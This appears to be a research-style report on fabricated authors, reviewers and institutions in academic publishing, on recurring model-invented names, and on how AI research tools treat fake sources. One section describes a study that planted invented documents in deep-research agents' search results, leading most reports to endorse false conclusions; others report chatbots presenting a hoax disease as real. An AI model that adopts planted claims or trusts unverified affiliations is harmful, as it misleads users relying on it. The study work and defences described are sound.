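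Other recommendations aim to make fraud harder. Organisers could look closely at profiles created just before a deadline, search for duplicates, and assign papers partly at random so that nobody can count on reviewing their own. Shah and colleagues also want universities to monitor email aliases, for example by flagging an address in Alan Turing's name that belongs to someone else, and to let outsiders confirm who owns an address.

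Linking reviewers to their papers would expose someone impersonating a real researcher, because the impostor can't sign in to the researcher's account. It might not expose Ychussie, because the mill really had submitted the papers under her name. Asking the university exposed Ychussie, but it wouldn't expose someone impersonating a real professor, because the university would confirm that the professor works there.

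| Check | Ychussie | Impostor with a university alias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the e-mail address work? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it a university address? | Fails | Passes |
| Does the named person have publications? | Passes | Passes |
| Does the university know the name? | Fails | Passes |
| Does the person answer at an address found independently? | Passes if the only address is the one in her papers | Fails |
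| Does the account match the one that submitted the earlier papers? | Passes if the mill kept the account | Fails |

No single row catches both, but asking the university and also writing to an independently found address would. These checks take time, and requiring a university address would exclude honest reviewers, a surprising number of whom have none, according to Shah and colleagues. Richard Northover, who works on identity at STM, told Retraction Watch that checks should depend on the risk in each case, and publishers' new identity rules take the same approach.

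### How common are fake reviewers?

Nobody knows how many peer reviewers are invented. Shah, drawing on his experience with AI conferences, estimated to Retraction Watch that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At a conference with 10,000 reviewers, that would be 50 fake profiles. The 94 known cases would fit this rate if OpenReview's staff had examined 18,800 profiles, but the published report doesn't include how many they examined or how many impostors they missed. Shah said that OpenReview blocked all 94 before they could do any real damage, so we can learn little from these cases about how many papers such reviewers get accepted.

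Journals' figures are no easier to interpret. The 15% that Retraction Watch calculated in 2015 was a share of retractions, not of published papers, and it depended on a few publishers having looked. Retraction Watch's *BioMed Central retracting 43 papers for fake peer review* reports that the publisher had contacted institutions about another 60 papers that seemed to belong to the same scheme. Its journals had rejected those papers, so a count of retractions excludes them. The 55 articles in Kersjes's study came from one mill and four journals, and they show how that mill worked, not how many others there are.

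Investigators also find the careless cases most easily. Moon's reviews came back too fast, and whoever ran the accounts at SAGE's journal contacted an author directly. A fake reviewer who waits three weeks and asks for a few revisions would leave neither clue. Shah and colleagues know of no similar investigation at other platforms. In *Scholarly Publishing, Boundary Processes, and the Problem of Fake Peer Reviews*, Bell, Kingori and Mills found that scholars had paid little attention to fake peer review.

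Outsiders can do little to identify invented reviewers because most journals keep reviewers' names confidential. Smut Clyde could find invented authors by reading their papers, but only the publisher's own records revealed the 13 personas who had reviewed papers but not written any. An AI research assistant that checked every author in the mathematical literature would also have missed them. Nature reports that other publishers have found fictitious reviewers more often than fictitious authors, so fictitious reviewers may be more common.

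## How have language models changed the making of fake authors?

Over seven years, the paper mill behind Beatriz Ychussie got 55 papers into journals and made up 26 mathematicians. A language model can produce a name, a university post, a biography and a matching paper within minutes. But getting a journal to accept the paper still takes work, and the model-made authors that researchers have found so far appear mostly on platforms with no peer review.

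### Why the same names keep coming back

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. A request to "invent a fictional neuroscientist" doesn't specify a name, so the model keeps producing its most likely ones. Each conversation also starts with no record of the others, so the model cannot avoid a name that it gave another user a minute ago.

The names that language models favor are not common ones. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them and Elara in 13.1%. The researchers then searched the published training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Elara appears about once per million words in the web fiction OLMo learned from, but 1,221 times per million words in the generated stories.

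Models seem to pick up their overused names and words in the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model with smaller sets of examples and feedback on which answers people prefer. Even in that material, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven most overused words, which include Elias, Elara and "lighthouse", so a small amount of material may have had a large effect. The share of such stories rose from 3.0% in the first of these stages to 10.9% in the last. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories.

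Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite earlier research finding that people who rate models' answers tend to prefer familiar ones, which pushes models towards typical answers. Both explanations come from work on stories, not academic biographies, but some of the same names recur in both kinds of text.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested ways to stop the repetition, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. When given a list of names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead, and more than half of the names that exist in real civil registers disappeared. The rate fell to 0.4% when a program requested several sets of names from the model, kept count of the names already used,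 and picked a fresh set. Anyone who generates fake authors in bulk could use the same method, so repeated names expose only people who haven't done so.

### Which names come from which models

Brzozowski and Chung found the problem by accident. They were studying models that other researchers had trained on text written by Claude, and a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in five unrelated subjects. In spring 2026 they tested nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 30 prompts that asked for one fictional expert, such as the lead author of an invented paper, and 30 that asked for two, such as co-authors. Some models also got 30 prompts that asked for three.

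The names that models used most often differed by company. Gemini named its single expert Aris Thorne in 28 of 30 answers, and paired him with Lena Petrova in 11 of 30. Claude models most often used Elena Vasquez, in up to 20 of 30 answers and often with Marcus Chen. Claude Opus 4 frequently added a third colleague called Amara. The GPT models most often used Elara Voss, in up to 7 of 30 answers, with no regular partner.

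The results for Claude show how the names changed from one version to the next:

| Claude version | Vasquez, one expert requested | Vasquez, two requested | Chen, two requested | Both, two requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
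| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Each figure is based on 30 answers, so one answer changes it by about three percentage points. If the names Vasquez and Chen appeared independently of each other, we would expect both in about 13 of the 270 answers to the requests for two experts, but they appeared together in 26. This supports the claim that Claude tends to produce them as a pair, although chance would account for about five of the seven joint appearances in Sonnet 4, the version with the most.

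The pair had nearly vanished by 2026. Vasquez alone declined less steadily and was back at 30% in Opus 4.5. Brzozowski and Chung describe the decline as active suppression, but they cite no statement from Anthropic. The company may have trained the names out deliberately, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. Brzozowski and Chung also observed that later versions often use the first name Priya where earlier ones used Elena. Similarly, new favourites emerged when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the old ones.

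These invented experts have appeared in many places besides academic papers. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a company, Research Gold, that presented AI-generated medical research as human work. Its website listed Elena Vasquez as founder and lead methodologist until Maiberg wrote about the company.

The website of Springer Journals Online, the agency that offered to sell Richard Fateman authorship, seems to have carried a testimonial under the name Aris Thorne. Retraction Watch illustrated its October 2026 story about the agency with an image file named "aris_thorne_feedback". This wouldn't prove that the agency used Gemini to write the testimonial. Brzozowski and Chung found ready-made website templates with placeholder testimonials under names like Elena Vasquez, so a site can display an invented customer even if its owner never used a language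 model.

Some forgers need a name that readers will recognise, so they can't use an invented one. This is presumably why AI-generated papers in little-known journals carried the names of Alan Said and other prominent academics. Asaf reports a concern that doctoral students who see such names could be tempted to submit their own work to these journals.

### 1,655 papers in two months

The largest known set of papers by these authors is on Zenodo, the CERN repository. Anyone with a free account can upload a document there and get a real DOI for it.

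Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, two journal titles they had already seen next to the recurring names. They found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, archived by their authors with links to the publisher's DOIs. The other 1,655 listed one of the two non-existent journals and had only new Zenodo DOIs.

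Two websites do publish PDFs under these titles. They claim official serial numbers, one of which belongs to *Functional Materials*, a legitimate Chinese journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993. They also assign their own DOIs, but no agency has registered these, and they don't link to anything. Brzozowski and Chung think somebody noticed this problem and used Zenodo to get DOIs that work. The shared titles make that plausible, but we don't know who uploaded the records or whether the same people run the websites.

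Through 2025, one or two records a month appeared from the two journals. Then 991 appeared in March 2026 and 666 in April, about 27 a day, which is faster than anyone writes papers by hand. The two monthly figures add up to slightly more than the total, so one of them must be slightly wrong.

The author names also look as if a program generated them. Elena Vasquez is on 77 of the papers, Liam Chen on 74 and Sofia Jensen on 48, while eight Italian-sounding names appear on exactly 17 papers each. Of the most frequent names, only Vasquez was also common in the tests of the models. A search for that name alone would have found fewer than 5% of the records.

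The strongest evidence against these papers is their dates. Here is how the comparison works on one record, which is a made-up example with the same features as the real ones:

| Field | Who fills it in | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal | Uploader | *Journal of Functional Materials* |
| Publication date | Uploader | 15 June 2021 |
| Link to the publisher's DOI | Uploader | None |
| Date of DOI registration | DataCite's server | 18 March 2026 |

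The uploader can type any publication date but cannot change the DOI's registration date. In this example, the stated publication date is four years and nine months before the DOI was registered.

This gap does not prove fraud, because an honest researcher may archive a 2021 article in 2026, so the next step is to look for the original. Honest researchers normally link an archived article to the publisher's DOI, as in the records for the six genuine papers, but this record has no such link. A Crossref search for the journal also finds nothing. Some small but real journals don't register DOIs, so a careful checker would then look for other traces of the 2021 issue, such as a library catalogue entry or an archived web page. If there are none, nothing supports the claim that the paper existed before March 2026.

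The test exposes a false publication history but doesn't establish whether the author exists. Real people are named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and some are presumably researchers. Brzozowski and Chung say that in every case they documented, they found nobody with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution. The evidence against the Zenodo records would be just as strong if their authors had unremarkable names.

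Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records by May 2026. It may have screened them out, or it may not have reached them yet. The records were still active in DataCite then, so other services could collect them. Brzozowski and Chung report no action by Zenodo or DataCite, and neither does Maiberg, who covered their study in late August.

The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work, according to Maiberg. It also recently decided to cap how many papers one person can submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. Both measures work only if arXiv can tell people apart, because otherwise someone who is banned or reaches the cap can register again under a new name.

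### Papers written to cite other papers

Brzozowski and Chung also found 436 records with these names on ResearchGate, a social network for researchers that lets members upload papers without peer review. One profile, which ResearchGate had verified through an e-mail address at a Nigerian university, listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, none of which had been cited. One of the papers had as co-authors both Elena Vasquez, a name typical of Claude, and Aris Thorne, a name typical of Gemini.

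To see whether such papers were becoming more common, the researchers counted pages on which two of the recurring surnames appeared together. The monthly count rose sharply in December 2025 and peaked at 62 in April 2026. The count for comparable surnames with no link to language models stayed between 2 and 11. The timing is less certain than the increase because it assumes that ResearchGate's dates are upload dates. The paper with both Vasquez and Thorne is dated October 2024, seven months before the release of the earliest Claude version tested. Either older models already tended to produce the name, or somebody uploaded the paper after that date.

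A paper by an invented author can be useful even if nobody cites it, because it can supply citations to other work, as the invented chemists' papers did.

Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues investigated this trade in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) after one of them found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely named that person as an author. The topic fitted the researcher's expertise, but the text was nonsense and the co-authors did not exist at the institutions they named. Their search led them to a ResearchGate account whose owner had hundreds of papers but no trace outside the platform. Four similar accounts shared papers with it.

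The five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers. Those from before about 2022 seem to be genuine work by large groups of authors, including a particle physics paper from 2007. The researchers suspect that the account holders uploaded these to pass themselves off as co-authors. Since 2022, the accounts have posted several papers a month, mostly preprints with co-authors who seem not to exist. Many of these papers consist of loosely connected bullet points and have file names that differ only by a number.

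To find out who benefited, the researchers looked for papers with identical reference lists. Even two honest papers on the same topic would hardly ever cite exactly the same articles, let alone a paper on crop disease and one on network security by different authors. The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical lists in the ResearchGate data. In a comparison set of nearly 35,000 physics papers, they found 309 groups, most of them very small. Relative to the number of papers, identical lists were about nine times as common in the ResearchGate data.

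Some researchers got many of their citations from these groups. One had 27 citations on ResearchGate, 22 of them from papers with identical reference lists. Another had 436, including 224 from such papers. Some of the people cited may have paid nothing, because a citation seller may add other people's work to make a list look natural.

The study has two weaknesses. ResearchGate loads its pages in stages, so the researchers captured only about a quarter of the references and citations. Lists that match in their data could differ in the part they missed. They also inferred from how the papers read that language models had written them, but didn't test this systematically. The identical lists are evidence of coordination whether or not language models wrote the papers, but they don't show how much of this trade existed before language models.

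The preprint network that Elle O'Brien, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes uncovered is better evidence of what the models contribute. O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, received a citation alert for a paper and found it was a reworded copy of a preprint the three had written. Three of its six invented authors had the real authors' affiliations, at Michigan, Reykjavik University and Heidelberg University. A forger who copies the affiliations along with the text gets a set of institutions that fits the topic.

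Rewording also makes a copy harder to detect with software that looks for matching text. Liebel found the originals of other fake papers by searching for technical terms that a model would be unlikely to replace. He traced 15 papers on SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server, this way. According to Retraction Watch, SSRN had already removed 11 of them for plagiarism, and it removed the other four after the reporter asked about them.

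All 15 cited the same conference paper, which had 91 citations at the time. Only four came from publications of the two main computing associations, and the rest came from preprint servers. Liebel opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it and found that none mentioned it. The paper's author, one of the researchers who denied involvement, said he had asked for the fake papers' removal himself. Liebel acknowledges that somebody could automate such a scheme to make a colleague look like a fraud.

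### Rachel So, a disclosed AI author

The people behind Zenodo's Elena Vasquez have never identified themselves. *Project Rachel*, which Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) published under their own names, describes how they created an AI author to test how far the scholarly system would accept one. They called it Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", after checking that nobody in the same field published under that name.

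A script produced the first papers by sending topics to ScholarQA, which summarises scientific literature, and formatting its answers as manuscripts. The researchers later switched to an agent that ran on Claude 4.5 and looked up references in Semantic Scholar. They say that both versions cited only works that exist. Every paper states that Rachel So is an AI scientist. The papers covered subjects such as journals' policies on AI and the ethics of authorship, where mistakes would do less harm than in medicine.

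Journals and preprint servers forbid AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar indexed them there because it collects any public document that looks like an academic paper. The researchers also created a Google Scholar profile, and most of the papers have DOIs.

Between March and October 2025, Rachel So published more than ten papers. On 16 August, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that it was writing to an AI. The researchers declined. Ten days later, they recorded So's first citation, in a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. In November, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of the papers as its top source on academic journals' policies on AI-generated content.

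The ranking shows that a system can put a paper by a non-existent person first. The researchers also take it as a sign that Perplexity's algorithms recognised the paper as uniquely valuable, but it is weak evidence of quality because it came from a single query and the paper's title, *Policy of Academic Journals Towards AI-generated Content*, contains nearly all the words of the search. The review invitation matters more because Rachel So received it within about five months without any peer-reviewed publication, whereas the Ychussie mill used journal articles to make its reviewers credible.

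The obvious ethical objection is that the experiment deceived people despite the disclosure, which appears only in the papers and not in the Google Scholar profile or in citations. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably did not know that an AI had written the cited paper. They also decided not to tell the journal's editor, to avoid disturbing the experiment. They considered a name like "Rachel AI-Generated", which would have disclosed the AI authorship wherever it appeared, but rejected it because prejudice against AI would have distorted the results. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how the scholarly system treats an author presumed to be human, but it means the experiment depended on some people not knowing that the author was an AI.

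Critics could also say that the project evades the ban on AI authors. The researchers reply that they complied with the ban by avoiding journals and preprint servers, and that exposing gaps in the system will help improve the rules. They accept that others may see the project as a transgression.

Another objection is that the papers pollute the literature. The researchers answer that a handful of documented papers is negligible next to commercial citation fraud. That is true of this project, but it might not be if many others did the same, and the researchers' own account shows how little effort it takes. They propose a separate identifier for AI authors and separate journals for AI-generated research. Either would put the disclosure in the record itself, where a database or search tool could read it, but only if the AI author's creators choose to be honest.

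## What do AI research assistants do with a fake author or institution?

AI research assistants often repeat claims from authors and institutions that don't exist, and they are more likely to do so when the institution sounds prestigious. For example, Perplexity gave its top ranking to a paper by Rachel So, the disclosed AI author, but this was a single query on a harmless subject. A similar experiment in Sweden involved a disease.

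### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. The supposed cause was blue light from screens, and the symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. She taught students about language models and wanted a case they could follow from the first mention online to a chatbot's answer.

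To test whether AI would recognize a made-up disease, a scientist invented a researcher named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic and placed him at the fake Asteria Horizon University, in a fictional city. She said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she needed a university because universities rank highly as sources of information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server.

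The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The methods section said that the whole paper and its 50 participants were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini explained that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Chris Stokel-Walker reported these answers in a Nature feature in April 2026. Some were responses to questions that named the disease, which makes the mistake easier, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described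 only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

Human researchers made the same mistake. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots more confident. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server has removed both papers.

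Searching for Asteria Horizon University or reading the methods section would have exposed the author as fake. But we can't tell from the experiment how much the fake university contributed, because there was no version of the papers with a real university or with none. The two blog posts might have been enough by themselves.

It is also unclear how the disease got into the chatbots' answers. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But the chatbots were repeating claims about the disease within a few months, which is very little time for a page to be archived and used to train a released model. At least some probably found the pages through a web search. If so, they could also have searched for the university.

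A fair test of whether newer models are more careful needs false claims that nobody has debunked yet. The fake disease bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and several magazines have explained the hoax, so a newer model can give the right answer about it without checking any author.

### One misleading document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran such a test on "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly, take notes and write a long report. They took 100 research questions from an existing benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, invent a false answer to each. For a question about how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst, the false answer was that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian had added a setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it. The researchers checked by hand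 that all 100 answers were false.

DeepSeek then wrote documents supporting each false answer in four formats (academic paper, blog, news article and social media post) and attributed them to institutions at three levels of authority, with five institutions per level. Of the 6,000 possible documents, 5,933 passed the quality checks. The researchers inserted the documents into the agents' search results alongside the actual web results, without publishing any of them online.

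The researchers tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false answer as its own conclusion, so an agent could mention that answer and reject it without failing.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion when there were no misleading documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. More documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The documents' position in the search results also made little difference, but their timing had a large effect. When they appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it.

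The researchers tested the effect of the source by changing only the institution or only the format, using up to three documents per question. They ran the same comparison on Google's Gemini Deep Research.

| Document presented as | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
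| Paper, low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source agents, format mattered more than authority. Turning a paper into a social media post lowered the rate at which they were misled by 23.5 points, while moving it from a high-authority institution to a low-authority source lowered it by 14.8. Authority mattered more in Gemini, where the drop was 46 points for authority and 26 for format. Gemini was harder to mislead with a single document, at 27%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers could not alter Gemini's search results and had to supply the documents as local files. An agent might reasonably trust a file from its user more than a web page.

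"Low authority" here covers personal blogs, forums and unknown small centres. The web addresses changed too, from ".edu" and ".org" domains to blogging sites and discussion threads. Regional institutes and second-tier universities were in the medium group, which did nearly as well as the high one. So the results mostly reflect the difference between an institution and a hobbyist, rather than between a famous university and an obscure one.

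DeepSeek was instructed to generate realistic-sounding but made-up institution names, five for each of three authority levels on each of 100 questions, or up to 1,500 in total. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many match a real organisation. Some add a made-up centre to a real university's name, including the high-authority examples "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" and "ETH Zurich Institute for Theoretical Catalysis".

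They did not test whether looking institutions up in a registry such as ROR would have helped. For the names above, a lookup that accepted partial matches would find MIT and pass the document. One that required the full name would find nothing and fail the document, but it would also fail real research centres that the registry doesn't list separately.

The table allows a rough guess at how much a perfect lookup could help. If it led agents to treat every document from an invented institution as if it came from a blog or forum, adoption would fall from 61% to about 46% in the open-source agents and from 54% to 8% in Gemini. Checking institutions would leave most of the problem in place for the open-source agents, because they believed nearly half of the false papers without a respectable institution behind them.

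The experiment did not test invented authors. When the researchers were choosing a model to write the documents, the candidate GLM-5 kept adding unrequested people, such as "Dr. Elena Rostova" of a financial research institute. The researchers counted this against GLM-5 because a named expert would have been a second sign of authority that they could not control.

### Two defences

Before the tests, five language models with web search judged each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five rejected as false. The researchers told the models to search for the central claim and to check whether the named institution really published such work. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was one of the five judges, but as the model inside DeerFlow, it adopted the false conclusion in 65% of its reports. It could evidently spot a false document when that was its only task, but often failed to do so during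 a long research job.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of getting the agents to check. First, they added a paragraph to the user's question instructing the agent to treat everything it found as unverified, and to rely on an important claim only if it had a primary source or several independent ones. Second, they had another agent go through the finished report claim by claim, search for evidence, and correct or remove whatever it could not support.

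They tested both defences on DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. The added paragraph lowered this to 37% to 57%, and the second agent lowered it to 20% to 58%. Using both worked best for two of the three models, with rates as low as 15%, but the rate for Intern-S1-Pro was 62%, slightly worse than with either defence alone.

The likely reason is that the second agent searched the same contaminated sources as the first, so it could find the misleading document again and take it as confirmation. Checking a registry of institutions would avoid this problem because a forger can't add an entry by publishing a web page, but it could only have tested where a document came from.

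### Why a name carries weight

The preference for institutions also appears when models aren't searching or writing reports. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's birth date, and asked which was right. They then credited each table to a source and measured how far the models' answers shifted. Everything was invented, including the sources, so the models could not rely on the track record of a particular newspaper or agency.

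The models still preferred information with any source to information without one, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individual people and social media accounts. An academic title gave a person only a slight advantage. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference for institutions. In the experiment on research agents, by contrast, extra documents made little difference, perhaps because one was usually enough.

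The models in these tests had only a name by which to judge an unfamiliar source. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account is sensible if the document really comes from the registry, but a name alone doesn't show that it does.

### The same paper from a better university

Several teams have measured how much a university's name affects language models' judgment of a paper by showing them the same paper under different affiliations. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues asked nine models to review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to made-up authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the scores.

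Most comparisons were ties. Where the scores differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. On papers the conference had rejected, it favoured the highly ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.6%. Llama 3.1 70B gave tied scores in at least 95% of comparisons.

Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One called authors from Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign", while another listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might lack resources.

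The researchers also looked at the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible score before giving its final one. These showed a preference even where the final scores were equal. With Ministral 8B, for instance, the probability-weighted average score was higher for the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers, although the final score was higher in only 4.3%. Because any difference in the average counts, however small, the 68.6% figure shows that the preference was consistent but not that it was large.

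A publication record had a similar effect. In roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, an author described as having 100 papers at top venues got a higher score than the same author with none. The opposite was rare. The paper mill behind Beatriz Ychussie spent years building such records, though none as long.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one model, GPT-4o-mini, in much more depth. They took ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, reworded the titles and abstracts so the model could no longer identify the real authors, and attributed them to 40 invented names at four real universities. These were Harvard, Stanford, and two nearby public universities with much less prestige, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The model acted first as a journal editor and then as a specialist reviewer, producing 402,500 responses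 in all.

When a paper was attributed to one of the less prestigious universities, the editor scored its quality about 1.0% lower and the reviewer about 0.6% lower. The editor's scores fell in the physical, biological and social sciences, and the drop remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. The effect on decisions was weaker. The reviewer recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference. These were good papers that *PNAS* had already published, so there was little reason to reject them under any name, and the researchers expect a larger effect on borderline work.

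They also compared the same papers with and without a named author. Adding a fictitious author's name and a university lowered the share of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

One audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), found that institutional affiliation had no effect on the scores two open models gave to 165 ICLR submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to papers from prestigious institutions and 7.38 to papers from obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's scores were just as close together.

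This is good news about fairness, but less so about fake institutions, because Alharbi had invented all the obscure ones. The models gave papers from these institutions practically the same scores as anonymous papers. They didn't make up for this by reading closely, as they found only 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had planted in the papers, and 22.2% when told to cross-check figures and claims. They also gave nearly every paper a score between 7 and 8, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average, which left little room for a preference for Harvard to show.

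The other two audits show how the same tendency makes a tool both unfair and easy to deceive. If the word "Harvard" raises a score, an honest researcher at Bridgewater State is at a disadvantage they can't change, and a forger can get the higher score by typing "Harvard". In these audits, the models gave authors credit for universities where they had not worked.

Favoring papers from prestigious institutions can be reasonable, but only if the affiliations are true. Harvard chooses its staff carefully, and a reader with no time to study a paper may do well to take that into account. If a tool gives extra credit for an affiliation without confirming it, forgers will choose the most prestigious names, and those names will become less informative.

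Howell and colleagues recommend hiding names and affiliations from the model. They argue that this is more reliable than telling it to be fair, since earlier studies found that such instructions had superficial or unstable effects. Hiding these details would also stop a false affiliation from affecting the score, but a tool would still have to check separately whether the affiliation was real.

These audits all concern peer review and used models that are now at least a generation behind. A literature tool makes a similar judgement when it chooses which of 200 papers to include in a summary, but its preferences could be stronger or weaker than a reviewer's.

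### Retracted papers

Another way to find out whether research assistants check their sources is to see what they do with retracted papers. This evidence is indirect, because most retracted papers have real authors. But retraction is easier to check than identity, since a tool can look a paper up in Retraction Watch's public database of retractions.

In 2025, a team that included the medical researcher Weikuan Gu asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five of its answers and advised caution in three. That June, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the same papers (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus cited 18 of the 21, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions.

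Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers, down from 18. The improvement took two months and apparently came from the added data, not a better language model.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. These were the ten most cited retracted papers ever and five recent ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether it had been retracted, and finally why.

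| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which may be slow to add new retractions. General chatbots search more widely and can find a news story or a retraction notice.

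The scoring was strict. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticised" counted as wrong because it did not say the paper had been retracted, and one wrong answer out of five was enough to fail. The second column is too lenient, since a tool can do well in it by not finding the paper. With 15 papers, nearly all medical, small differences between tools mean little. The results also describe free versions from mid-2025, and Consensus was changing its retraction data during the study.

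A language model that can't search does much worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models labelled between 82% and 88% of these papers as not retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, they usually gave reasons that were partly or completely wrong. They wrongly labelled sound papers as retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers.

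The models mostly failed to identify retracted papers when the text had no retraction label. Their wrong answers often came with the explanation that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED". Given the full texts, the models classified these correctly in eight of nine cases.

Their training data may explain part of this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a sample of retracted papers from peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and found that for 79% of them, nothing else in the collection mentioned the retraction. The same study looked up 400 retracted papers in the scholarly index OpenAlex, which contained 397 of them and had marked 392 as retracted. A model that relies on its training will therefore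 usually miss a retraction that a tool could almost always find by checking OpenAlex. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it already removed papers that OpenAlex had flagged.

Even this check can miss retractions. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not call its database comprehensive, because an accurate one must be compiled by hand and nobody has the resources to make it complete. Publishers also label retractions in different ways, and copies of a paper can stay online without a label. Retractions often come years after publication, as happened with Ychussie.

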